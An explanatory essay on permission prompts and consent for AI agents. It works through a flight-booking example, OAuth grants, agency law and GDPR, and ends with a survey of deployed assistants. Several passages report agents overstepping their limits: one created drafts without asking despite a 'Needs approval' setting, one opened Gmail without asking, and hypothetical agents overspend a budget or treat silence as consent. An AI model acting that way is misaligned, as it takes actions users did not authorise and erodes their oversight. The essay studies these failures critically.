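# Consent and permission prompts for actions taken by AI agents

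## What an agent's permission request is and where it appears

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out actions for a person, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file, through software tools or a web browser. Some of those actions spend money, give away private data or cannot be undone. Developers therefore make the software stop and show a permission prompt, a request that the person can allow or refuse before the agent takes an action or is granted access. Clicking "Allow" creates an authorisation, which permits the action in the system whether or not the person read the prompt. An authorisation can be technically valid without meaningful consent, which requires the person to understand what they are authorising, be able to refuse, and intend to go ahead.

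Suppose a person types to an assistant, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday under 250 euros and put it in my calendar." The assistant finds a seat for 243 euros and then runs into three obstacles. It doesn't have access to the calendar, and only the calendar's provider can grant it, on the provider's own web page. The airline requires a passport number, entered in a form on the airline's site. The person also has to approve the payment, so the assistant's app shows a card in the chat with the price. Before the payment goes through, the fare rises to 268 euros.

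### From an instruction to a click

The assistant's language model produces only text, so it cannot reach the calendar or the airline directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes how the model and the application divide the work. The application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, which specifies one tool and its inputs. The application runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then produces another call or a final answer. For the Lisbon errand, the calls might be a flight search, a booking and a new calendar event.

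Many websites offer no such tools, so the agent has to operate the page itself. In Google's *Computer use*, the application sends the model a screenshot and an instruction, which in the sample is to search for flights from San Francisco to Hawaii. The model replies with an action, such as a click at x = 450, y = 120, and a one-line reason. The coordinates are on a 1000 by 1000 grid, so on a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels the application clicks at pixel (648, 108), then takes a new screenshot and sends it back. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a short script, which can contain loops and many clicks.

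The way an agent acts affects what a user is asked to approve, because a permission prompt most naturally covers one call. With a booking tool, one call is "book this flight, for this passenger, at 243 euros". With an agent that works from screenshots, one call is a click at a point on the screen, and the application needs other information to identify that point as the Pay button. With a script, one call may run a dozen steps.

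### Pausing, asking and resuming

Since the model only proposes actions, the application can hold a proposal back. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks a tool (in the sample, one that cancels a customer's order) as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it. It then returns the pending requests and the state of the run, which the application can store if the person is away. Once the application has collected a decision to approve or reject each request, the same run continues from that state, and the person does not have to start a new turn.

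The application also has to tell the model about a refusal, because the model otherwise has no information about why nothing happened. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the application prints the model's script and waits for the person to type "yes". If the person types anything else, including "Yes" with a capital, the application sends the model a message that the user declined.

Other systems handle the pause differently. In AG-UI's *Interrupts*, a protocol page for people who build agent interfaces, the run ends at the question and a new run starts with the person's answer. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard for connecting assistants to outside services, a service that needs an answer midway through a job returns an "input required" result containing its question. The person may see much the same thing in each case, but how long a request remains open can differ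 a lot. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives minutes as the typical wait for a question from an outside service, and months or years for an approval step in the application's own workflow. Its sample expense claim waits seven days, then stops with an error and a note that it is escalating to a manager.

Developers can mark a tool so that calls to it pause for permission. This method is blunt but dependable, because the mark applies whatever the model outputs. Google also runs a safety system that can label a proposed action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked. A less strict method is a written instruction to the model. Google's sample instruction tells the agent to complete all the preparation and stop before the final "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". This works only as long as the model follows the instruction. OpenAI advises developers to put controls in the application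 as well as in the model's instructions.

None of this guarantees that a person answers the request. OpenAI's sample for cancelling an order prints "Approval required" and approves the request on the next line. Google's sample prints its warning and returns "CONTINUE". Both are stubs for developers to replace with a real prompt, so it would be unfair to read them as advice. But they show that the run needs only a value in a data structure to resume, and another program can supply it. In automatic review, a language model supplies that value, deciding in the person's place whether an action may go ahead.

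### The four surfaces

A surface is the part of the screen where a request appears. Four matter for agents.

| Surface | Who draws it | Who receives the answer | Where the person can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message or card | The assistant's app | The assistant's app, which may pass it on to a service | The assistant's settings; a one-time approval leaves nothing to change |
| Web page | The site's operator, such as the airline or the calendar provider | That operator | The account settings on that site |
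| Browser dialog | The browser | The browser, which applies it to the site | The browser's site settings |
| Operating-system dialog | The operating system | The operating system, which applies it to the app | The system settings |

*User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, describes two patterns for permission requests in chat. For a tool that the agent may call repeatedly, a dialog opens above the text box with the tool's name, a short explanation and a menu for how long the permission should last. For a single consequential action, such as releasing new software to customers, a card in the conversation lists the details and lets the user approve or reject the action. The outcome stays in the transcript as "Approved", "Rejected" or "Request expired". The payment card in the Lisbon errand follows this second pattern. Some assistants instead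 ask in an ordinary message, and the model then usually has to judge whether the reply means yes.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) provides a form inside the assistant's app for ordinary questions and a web page outside it for sensitive ones, so that the sensitive answers do not pass through the app. In the later Model Context Protocol (2026), the app gets the result from the outside page by sending its original request again. Opening that page can require its own prompt. The Agent Client Protocol, which builds on the same modes, requires the app to identify the agent that is asking, offer ways to decline and cancel, and show the site's host name and obtain consent before opening the page.

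It matters who types the passport number. If the person enters it on the airline's page in their own browser, the assistant's app need never see it, but if the agent enters it, the app has to hold the number and needs permission to disclose it. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. An earlier version of its guide, *Computer use*, therefore says the agent should ask before typing and name the data, the recipient and the purpose. Google's sample instruction also lists revealing personal identifiers among the things to confirm, but it has the agent ask after filling in the form. That looks too late for a passport number, since a web page can read a field before anyone presses "Submit".

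Browser dialogs appear when a site requests access to the person's location or camera, or permission to send notifications. The browser, rather than the site, displays the dialog and stores the answer. An agent operating the browser may encounter the dialog before the person does. Under OpenAI's earlier guide, the agent may accept it if the person's initial instruction explicitly allows that.

An operating-system dialog governs what an app may do on the device, and an agent can have its own permission requests as well. OpenAI's Codex, an agent that can operate a Mac, asks for permission before it uses each app and keeps an "Always allow" list in its own settings. The Privacy & Security section of macOS System Settings separately controls whether Codex can record the screen or use the accessibility controls. A user who wants to withdraw both permissions has to change both settings.

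So a person who wants to undo something must first know who asked. Surface attribution means judging which party (website, app, browser, operating system or assistant) is showing a given piece of interface. This can be hard because a chat card, an airline's form and a browser dialog may all appear in one window within a few minutes, and a web page can imitate a browser dialog.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

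The calendar request uses OAuth, the common web standard by which a person lets one service act on their account at another without sharing a password. Products often call the resulting link a connector. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, examine how well OAuth suits agents. In the Lisbon errand the usual flow runs like this:

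1. The assistant's app finds that it has no calendar access. It prepares a request that identifies the app and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is the set of actions or data that a grant covers, here `calendar.read` and `calendar.write`.
2. The app sends the person's browser to the calendar provider's authorisation page.
3. The person signs in there. The password goes to the provider and never to the assistant. Someone with an open session may not notice this step at all.
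4. The provider's page names the app and lists the scopes, ideally in plainer words than the ones above.
5. The person chooses to grant or deny.
6. After a grant, the provider sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for the grant.
7. The app attaches the token to each calendar request, and the provider's server checks that the token covers it. A second token, the refresh token, lets the app obtain new access tokens, so access can continue long after the browser window has closed.

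The flow is designed for a person who has just asked for something and remembers what it was. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a Saturday picnic. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather and looks into parks, and on Tuesday afternoon she gets a page listing `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. She may well want to know which park it chose and whether there is a fee, but the page only lets her grant or deny. Without the context of Monday's request, she can hardly tell the page from a phishing attempt. The Lisbon errand is quicker, so the person will probably remember it, but the standard still has no agreed way to put "for your Lisbon flight" on the page.

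Withdrawing the grant is similarly limited, because OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time and, as Chen and colleagues point out, has no command for cancelling everything connected with one task. The scope is also far wider than the errand, since `calendar.write` covers the calendar in general and the errand needs only one new event on one Friday. Over-granting means allowing more access or action than the task needs or the person intended.

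The token can also go to a service the assistant uses. If the assistant books through a travel service that needs its own access to the user's calendar, the travel service receives the token. The Model Context Protocol treats this authorisation separately from the assistant's own connection to the travel service, and the assistant's credentials don't change.

### Account access, single approvals and standing permissions

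The user is asked for access to an account on the calendar page and for approval of one action on the payment card. Chen and colleagues describe this as the difference between authority at the "grant layer", meaning what the agent may do in principle, and evidence at the "execution layer", meaning proof that the user agreed to the details of a particular transaction. For example, a token that permits booking does not show that the user agreed to a particular flight at a particular price.

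South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, also treat the two requests differently. For the calendar, they see no reason to change the familiar grant flow. For a flight, they object to giving the model a credit card number and telling it to stay within a budget, because the limit then depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attacks. They would rather authorise the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit. In the Lisbon errand, "under 250 euros" is part of a sentence the model reads, and nothing enforces it unless someone writes a check into the software. Ordinary OAuth scopes have no standard way to set a spending limit.

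A standing permission covers future actions without asking again. People often grant it in the same dialog as a single approval, just by choosing a different menu option. The Cloudscape Design System menu offers "Allow this time", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". OpenAI's *Human in the loop* also describes how a developer can make one approval last for the rest of a run. An account grant also lasts, but it works separately from a standing permission. An assistant with a valid calendar token may still ask before creating each event, and "Always allow" on the calendar tool has no effect once the person has withdrawn the token at the provider.

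The fare is now 268 euros. The person's click approved 243, and the original instruction allowed anything under 250, so neither covers the new price. A fare of 248 would have met the instruction but not matched the card, and a designer would have to decide which limit applies. The outcome depends on what the software stored while it waited. If the pending call contains the amount, the booking service can reject the mismatch and the app can show a new card. If the pending call is a click on the Pay button, the click still works and buys a ticket at 268 euros.

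OpenAI and Google both warn developers about the time between a person's approval and the agent's action. Google's sample instruction has the agent look at the latest screen after the person confirms. One of OpenAI's samples checks the click again just before making it, because the page may have changed since the approval. That check compares positions on the page, which is enough for the sample's parcel-pickup page, but a Pay button that stayed in place while the price beside it changed would pass. Chen and colleagues want the approval of a high-impact action tied to its specific details, and they want those details checked before the action takes effect. They find no standard way to do that in OAuth as it stands.

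## What consent to a delegated action requires

A booking service can compare the fare with the approval to check which price the person clicked on, but this doesn't show whether they read it or realised the click would buy anything. Hospitals have had the same problem for decades, since a patient can sign a form with little idea of what the surgeon plans to do, which is why much of the theory of consent comes from medicine.

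### The conditions of informed consent

Writers on medical ethics usually list five conditions for consent: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and the act of consenting. In the Lisbon errand, the payment prompt has to show the flight and the price, and the person has to understand both. Nobody may trick or threaten them into agreeing, they must be capable of making such a decision, and they must press the button intending to buy.

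Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, prefer a list of seven elements of consent. They separate deciding in favour of a plan from authorising someone to carry it out, a change that is useful for agents. A person who types "the 243 one looks best" has decided on a ticket but hasn't yet told the assistant to buy it.

They also think that no list of conditions amounts to a definition, because people use "informed consent" in two senses, a distinction that goes back to Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In the first sense, autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally authorises something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the second, an approval is "effective" if it satisfies an institution's rules. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously agree to treatment but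 lack the legal power to consent, while an adult may sign a valid form without reading it. Clicking "Allow" satisfies the software's rules just as that unread signature satisfies the hospital's. Meaningful consent is much closer to autonomous authorisation.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish understanding *that* one is authorising something from understanding *what* one is authorising. In a chat window, a person might read every detail of a flight but mistake the payment prompt for a search result, or know they are buying a ticket but misread the date.

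Philosophers disagree about whether people give valid consent when they had a fair chance to understand and didn't take it. Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes another position, that consent is valid if people know they understand poorly and prefer to go ahead anyway. On Bromwich and Millum's view, someone who approves a card clearly marked "268 euros" without looking has probably consented, but on Faden and Beauchamp's view they haven't given an autonomous authorisation. The more lenient view seems reasonable for deciding who should bear the consequences of a careless click, but it is less useful for deciding whether people control what their agents do. A doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious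 risk should explain it again, whoever is to blame, and a designer who learns that users misread a card has a similar reason to change it.

The conditions also become stricter as the stakes rise. Patients sign detailed consent forms before surgery, but aren't expected to for a routine blood draw. Similarly, consent to add a calendar entry, which the person can delete in a second, has to meet much looser conditions than consent to buy a non-refundable ticket.

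### The EU's legal test, and what it governs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, sets similar conditions. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains these four terms in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. In the guidelines' example, a photo-editing app won't work unless users switch on location tracking, which the app also uses for advertising. That consent is invalid because photo editing requires neither location tracking nor advertising. An assistant that refused to book any flight until it could read the user's calendar would raise a similar problem. Consent is specific if it relates to a stated purpose, with a separate choice for each purpose.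 A company that obtained calendar access to add trips and later wanted to use the entries to target advertisements would have to ask again or find another legal ground.

To be informed, the person must know at least who is asking, for what purpose, what kind of data is involved and that they can withdraw. Someone who thinks the calendar provider wants the data, when the assistant's company does, lacks the first of these facts, so surface attribution is a legal matter as well as a design problem. Finally, unambiguous consent takes a statement or a clear affirmative act. Article 7 of the regulation, *Conditions for consent*, requires the company to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The EDPB says a company can support such a claim by showing its request to panels of customers, asking what they understood, and revising the request until they understand it.

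The GDPR's test for consent applies to the processing of personal data, and consent is only one of six lawful grounds for that processing. An airline that needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket will probably rely on its contract with the passenger instead. Whether someone agreed to spend 268 euros depends on contract law, payment rules and the agency law described below. A prompt could meet the GDPR test for sharing a passport number and still leave it unclear whether the person wanted the flight.

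### Which steps an instruction already covers

A patient usually consents to a plan the surgeon has already made, whereas someone who asks an assistant to book a flight authorises the assistant before it has worked out the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people consent to an act "under a certain description". In delegation the description is the instruction, and many sequences of steps would fit "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday under 250 euros and put it in my calendar".

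The law of agency has dealt with this for human delegates. It covers cases where one party, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to deal with third parties. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of authority:

- Express authority covers what the principal has said or written. Here it covers booking a flight to Lisbon on Friday, for less than 250 euros, and adding it to the calendar.
- Implied authority covers the steps that are necessary or usual for carrying out the instruction, as a reasonable agent would understand it. Searching for fares is an easy case, and so is filling in the passenger's name. Travel insurance falls outside, because the person can fly without it. So does a fare of 268 euros, since nobody can infer authority to break a limit from an instruction that sets one.
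- Apparent authority concerns what an outsider may reasonably believe on the strength of the principal's conduct. As South and colleagues explain, the principal can be responsible for an act that looked authorised even if they never authorised it. An airline that receives a booking from a signed-in customer with a saved card has little reason to suspect a broken budget.

The passport number is a harder case. The airline may need it, and a human assistant who already had it would normally pass it on without asking, but guidance from OpenAI and Google calls for agents to confirm before revealing such details. These positions are compatible because an agent can have the authority to take a step and still have good reason to ask first when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Some products use a form of implied authority, treating an instruction as permission for the steps it seems to need.

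Apparent authority protects the airline, but it doesn't reliably show what the passenger agreed to. When the agent is a person, the law resolves differences between apparent authority and actual agreement afterwards. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) recommends agency law as a framework for AI agents partly because human agents owe their principals duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and wrong them by exceeding the delegated scope. Its example of overstepping is an agent that collects training data for its model's provider while working for the user.

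The analogy fails here because software is not a legal agent. A travel agent who overspends by 18 euros can owe the client that money, but an assistant can't owe anything. The client needs a claim against a company, and whether they have one depends on the company's terms and local law. Implied authority also relies on what a reasonable agent would understand, and it is unclear how to apply that standard to a model's output. South and colleagues say that intent, consent and observable authority are hard to apply to autonomous systems. They describe a dispute in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible. But that chatbot acted for the seller, so the case offers little guidance on an assistant that acts for the buyer.

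US law on electronic transactions avoids the question of agency. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and according to *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which terms an agent has accepted, the Act binds people to contracts that their electronic agents form, including contracts they don't know about. The Act offers some relief to a person who makes an error while dealing with an automated system that gives no chance to correct it. This relief suits a mistyped date better than an assistant that overspends. So a contract can bind someone who never meaningfully consented to it, and a valid ticket proves little about what that person wanted.

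Designers can still use the distinction between express and implied authority to decide when to prompt. The software should ask if a sensible human assistant, given the same instruction, would check with the person before acting. If the assistant would act without checking, a prompt adds little unless a mistake would be serious.

### The argument from unforeseeable steps

*From Chat to Agent* (2026) argues that consent is "structurally broken" across systems built on language models. Claims from several other recent papers can be assembled into an argument for a conclusion nearly that strong:

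1. Meaningful consent requires the person to understand what they are authorising.
2. When a person instructs an agent or grants it access, nobody can yet list the steps it will take.
3. A person who can't foresee the steps doesn't understand what they are authorising.
4. Prompts before each step don't repair this, because one step may not contain the information needed to judge it.
5. So prompts can't secure meaningful consent, whether they appear at the start or along the way.

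The first premise comes from Faden and Beauchamp and is also part of the definition of "meaningful consent". The second is hard to deny. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how one task can set off a series of smaller actions across several services, with retries and fallbacks when something fails. If the airline's site is down, for instance, the assistant may turn to a travel agency that requires a new account and a phone number. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way of authorising agents, says it is infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform.

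*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) supplies the fourth premise. Suppose the assistant asks to read the user's calendar, and an hour later asks to send the travel dates to someone selling the user a bicycle, to arrange a pickup. Each request looks harmless, but if the user approves both, a stranger learns when the flat will be empty, a consequence that appears in neither prompt.

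But this premise only shows that a step *may* lack the necessary information, and the conclusion requires that it nearly always does. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, a design document from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, reports that people often make rational decisions about notifications, location, the camera and the microphone, because they can see what they would gain and have a fair idea of how a site could abuse the access. This is modest evidence, since the document gives no figures and deals with websites rather than agents. Still, a card that names a flight and a total price looks more like a camera request than like the technical permissions that Chromium says people can't judge.

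The third premise is the weakest, because it treats understanding a task as foreseeing its steps. Patients can consent to surgery without foreseeing each incision, as long as they understand the material facts, meaning those a reasonable person would want in order to decide. Most of an agent's clicks aren't material in this sense. The obvious reply is therefore that consent to a bounded task is enough. The person agrees to a result and some limits, and the agent chooses the steps. Chromium quotes a definition of security by the researcher Ka-Ping Yee that uses the same idea, in which a system is secure for a user if each party can do only what the user believes it can do. The GDPR also allows for this idea, since one consent may cover different operations that serve the same purpose, but it can't cover an open-ended set of them, as JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, a lawyers' guide to the regulation,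 points out.

The strength of this reply depends on the bounds, and people leave things out when they set them. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented errand much like the Lisbon one. Alice asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning "for under $250". She doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the listed fare or the final charge, or whether the agent should ask before going slightly over. The agent has to fill these gaps, and may not fill them as Alice would have.

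A limit also has to apply to the whole task when several agents share the work. In the same example, one agent chooses an 8:00 AM flight, a second picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. Each checks its own part but none checks the total, so Alice pays $263, which is more than she authorised. Wu and colleagues conclude that the software has to compare actions with the authorisation while the task is running. Theirs is a position paper, so the example illustrates how such a failure can occur but is not evidence of how often it does.

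The person must also be able to withdraw consent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on whether users may send agents into their own accounts, defines a delegation right as revocable and limited in scope. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that a withdrawal partway through a task may not reach every service involved. Withdrawing permission also doesn't refund a ticket the agent has already bought.

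Users can't consent to some effects of an action, even if they set its limits well. If the assistant cancels a shared meeting to make room for the flight, the user can't agree on their colleagues' behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined. It rarely found that those people were notified or had a way to challenge the action.

So the argument counts against open-ended grants, and against effects that nobody thought to limit, but it doesn't show that prompts can never secure meaningful consent. "Handle my travel from now on" resembles the general consent, or carte blanche, that bioethicists usually discourage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes giving up decisions as easier to accept when people can take them back at any time. A standing permission comes close to that if it has a spending cap, a record of what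 the agent did and an easy way to end it, but not if ending it requires finding the right settings page.

### A typed "yes, go ahead" after the price rises

Suppose the assistant writes that the fare has gone up to 268 euros, 18 over the 250-euro limit, and asks whether to buy the ticket. The person types "yes, go ahead". This reply gives express authority to buy that ticket at that price and replaces the limit for this purchase. It doesn't cover a further rise to 275 euros or a seat fee, and it doesn't raise the limit for the next trip.

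If the assistant had written "The fare has changed. Shall I continue?", the same reply would authorise much less. The person might think the fare had fallen. They might also take "continue" to mean that the assistant will go on searching, and not know they were authorising a purchase. The application may record an identical approval for either prompt.

A bare "yes" agrees to whatever the assistant just proposed, so the assistant's message needs to state the price and say that it will make the purchase. The reply is also ambiguous if the assistant has just asked two questions, for example about the fare and about a checked bag. The EDPB observes that the most literal way for people to make a written statement of consent is to write out exactly what they agree to, as in "Yes, buy it at 268 euros." An assistant could ask for such a reply when the amount is large, although this would be tiresome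 for an 18-euro difference.

The price rise puts some pressure on the person, but it isn't coercion in the sense philosophers usually mean, which requires a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they consent. Someone who declines keeps their money and doesn't get a ticket. A false warning that only one seat remains would be different, because deception undermines consent even when the person clearly agrees.

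### A scope list approved on a provider's page

The person clicks "Allow" on the calendar provider's page, which lists the permissions `calendar.read` and `calendar.write`. Under the provider's rules, this authorises the assistant's app to read and change the calendar for as long as its tokens work. It doesn't authorise the flight purchase, and it gives no evidence that the person wants any calendar change beyond the one they asked for.

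The listed scopes also let the agent open last month's medical appointments. The person can't narrow them to fit the errand because of how OAuth scopes work. *Anumati* describes them as "discrete, static, and binary". South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it may do with them. The provider's page covers only resource scoping. The task limit remains in the chat, which the provider can't see.

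*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. In this case, the app could hold the broad token and still block any calendar change that the Lisbon instruction doesn't cover. The person would have a narrower limit but would depend on the app to enforce it.

If the assistant's company relies on consent to process the calendar data, the page may also fail the GDPR test, because a list of scopes identifies the data but not the purpose. "Add the trips you book to your calendar" would state the purpose, and it follows Chromium's advice to ask people about usefulness before technical capability. If the company also relied on consent to train models on the entries, it would need a separate request that the person could refuse without losing the calendar feature.

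### Silence taken as agreement

Suppose the assistant writes, "The fare is 268 euros. I'll book it in ten minutes unless you tell me not to." The person is in a meeting with their phone off, so they don't reply, and the assistant buys the ticket. Their silence does not authorise the purchase. The assistant's only authority comes from the original instruction, which covered only fares under 250 euros. Beauchamp and Faden reject the idea that a patient's silence after disclosure could be informed consent, and in this case there may not even have been disclosure.

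Under Recital 32 in the European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016), silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent to the processing of personal data. Lefevre, in *Cookie Walls And Scrolling Don't Make The Grade*, reports that the regulators' 2020 guidelines also rule out scrolling and swiping through a page. By the same standard, scrolling past a card in a chat wouldn't count as approving the release of a passport number.

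Silence can express consent where both sides share a convention. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has agreed to the blood draw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even critics of "presumed consent" accept a failure to protest as consent in such a setting. The patient is present and knows what the nurse is about to do. An assistant that sends a message to a switched-off phone has no assurance that the user is present or knows what it is about to do. Even if it correctly predicts that the user would have paid the extra 18 euros, the user hasn't agreed to pay it.

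The same message would be harmless if the fare were still 243 euros and the person had asked for no further check before payment. Their instruction would already cover the purchase, and the ten minutes would give them a chance to change their mind. They could also have said at the start, "If it goes up, book it at anything under 280 unless I object within ten minutes." That sentence would then authorise the purchase, and their later silence would only mean that they hadn't objected. The app would still have to deliver the notice, because the rule they set gave them a chance to object.

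## What deployed assistants ask, and on which surface

Products, and sometimes two modes of the same product, differ in how far they treat an instruction as permission. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works on files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operated a remote browser) and Codex.

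The researchers set up each agent with a new account, looked through its menus for permission settings, and connected a Gmail account created for the experiment or opened a folder of files. They then gave the agent tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the agent could still act. This method can reveal behaviour missing from a product's documentation, but not how often it occurs across all users or what those users think they have allowed.

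### ChatGPT and Claude in June 2026

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. A user similarly reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, having to confirm every time ChatGPT updated the status or time estimate of an entry in a work list kept in Notion, an online workspace. The user wanted an option to allow bulk edits for thirty minutes.

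Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the agent mode's browser, which ran on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI (AI Agent Index, *ChatGPT Agent*). The agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed approval for the same access. A person who had seen the chat mode ask about every calendar entry would reasonably expect the agent mode to ask too. The researchers don't report testing whether the agent mode would stop before a purchase.

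Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log of the tool call had the entry `approvalRequired: false`, so the app didn't require a click for that call. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what the software did. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and conclude that Claude was sometimes using automatic review.

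Someone who types "draft an email to the hotel" has asked for a draft and can delete it afterwards. Under agency law, the request covers creating the draft. But the person has also chosen "Needs approval" over "Always allow", which is also an instruction. People who expect to see the details before anything happens may word their requests loosely, and here they would lose that check. They also couldn't turn off the automatic review without disabling the tool entirely.

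Claude Cowork had a different problem with revoking permissions. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept theirs when reopened, contrary to the wording of Cowork's dialog. The researchers found no way to remove a folder permission for good except by uninstalling the app or using an operating system control, where one existed.

Codex handled automatic review more openly, with a visible setting that was off by default and easy to turn off again. But once on, the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the reviewing model approve calendar edits while still approving payments themselves.

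### Changes since the walkthrough

ChatGPT's permissions no longer match what the researchers saw. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists "Always ask", which asks before both reads and changes, and "Allow read actions", which asks only before changes. A third option, "Allow low-risk actions", approves low-risk actions automatically and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. It applies unless another setting overrides it, so some actions that needed a click in June may now go ahead without one.

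OpenAI also offers "Allow all actions" for some apps, and warns that it carries elevated risk because actions may run without another confirmation. In a company account, the employer's policy can determine which prompts appear, so the person who sees them may not have chosen when they appear.

The new default would probably please the Notion user, but it makes ChatGPT harder to predict because users have to guess which actions OpenAI classes as low-risk. Adding a flight to a calendar probably qualifies if the calendar is private, but might not if it is shared with forty colleagues.

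The agent mode seems to be gone. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that its agent functions would move into ChatGPT and Codex. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* describes a single desktop app, introduced from 9 July, with Chat, Work and Codex modes. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, users report that Work has replaced agent mode. One found that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site required a sign-in. OpenAI's notice mentions login support "where available", so that limit may affect only some versions. The Gmail result comes from the old agent mode, so it doesn't establish what Work does with a mailbox.

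Less is known about Claude. Michael and Roesner reported the draft problem to Anthropic on 2 July, but the October version of their paper mentions neither a reply nor a fix, so it is unclear whether "Needs approval" still behaves as it did in the summer.

### What the prompts show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 production agents as of April 2026, many of them tools for programmers. They worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Fifteen of the agents can pause for approval, and most of those ask about one command or call at a time. The requests people see differ a good deal. In the table below, the first two columns come from the survey, and the third gives a hypothetical equivalent for the Lisbon errand.

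| What the prompt shows | Examples | Equivalent for the Lisbon errand |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | "Allow this action?" |
| The raw command or call | Claude Code | `book(flight_id=8841, fare=243)` |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, when the agent wants wider access | "This will charge your card. The ticket is non-refundable." |
| A before-and-after comparison | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code reviews | Friday's calendar as it is now, and with the flight added |
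| A plan in outline | Devin | "Find a fare under 250 euros, book it, add it to your calendar" |
| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | "Book Lisbon, 243 euros", with the fare rules underneath |

Programmers can often judge a raw command, but most other people can't. Wang and colleagues also point out that the most detailed displays accompany the less common requests. Prompts usually show a comparison for a file edit and an outline for a plan, while the more common prompt about a single command tends to show only the command. These are the researchers' assessments of the designs, and they didn't test how well anyone understood the prompts.

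Prompts also differ in the answers they offer. The simplest offer only "allow" and "deny", and the most common production design adds a way to remember the choice. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person change an action's details before approving it. If the right flight came with an unwanted seat fee, the person could remove the fee and approve the rest. With only "allow" and "deny", they would have to refuse and explain the problem in the chat. Devin, a coding agent, takes comments on its plan and then asks again when the code is ready for review. A travel assistant could likewise get approval for the plan first and the ticket later.

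Wang and colleagues conclude that no production system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and that none checks each later action against the person's original request. Michael and Roesner's findings seem to conflict with this. Only weeks later, Claude appears to have let a draft through because the person had requested it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has an "auto mode" in which a model decides on approvals. Products may have changed between April and June, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public documents can miss internal mechanisms. It is therefore safer to treat their figure of 15 as the number of products with an approval feature than as the number that always ask for approval.

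They also treat the popularity of prompts as evidence that human involvement works better than full automation. That inference seems too strong. A company might add an approval button because it is cheap to build, or because it lets the company point to the user's click if something goes wrong.

### What the click actually permits

*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 18 web agents. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the review found a gap between the "interaction-level" authorisations users select and the broader "system-level" authorisations that then take effect. It also found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them.

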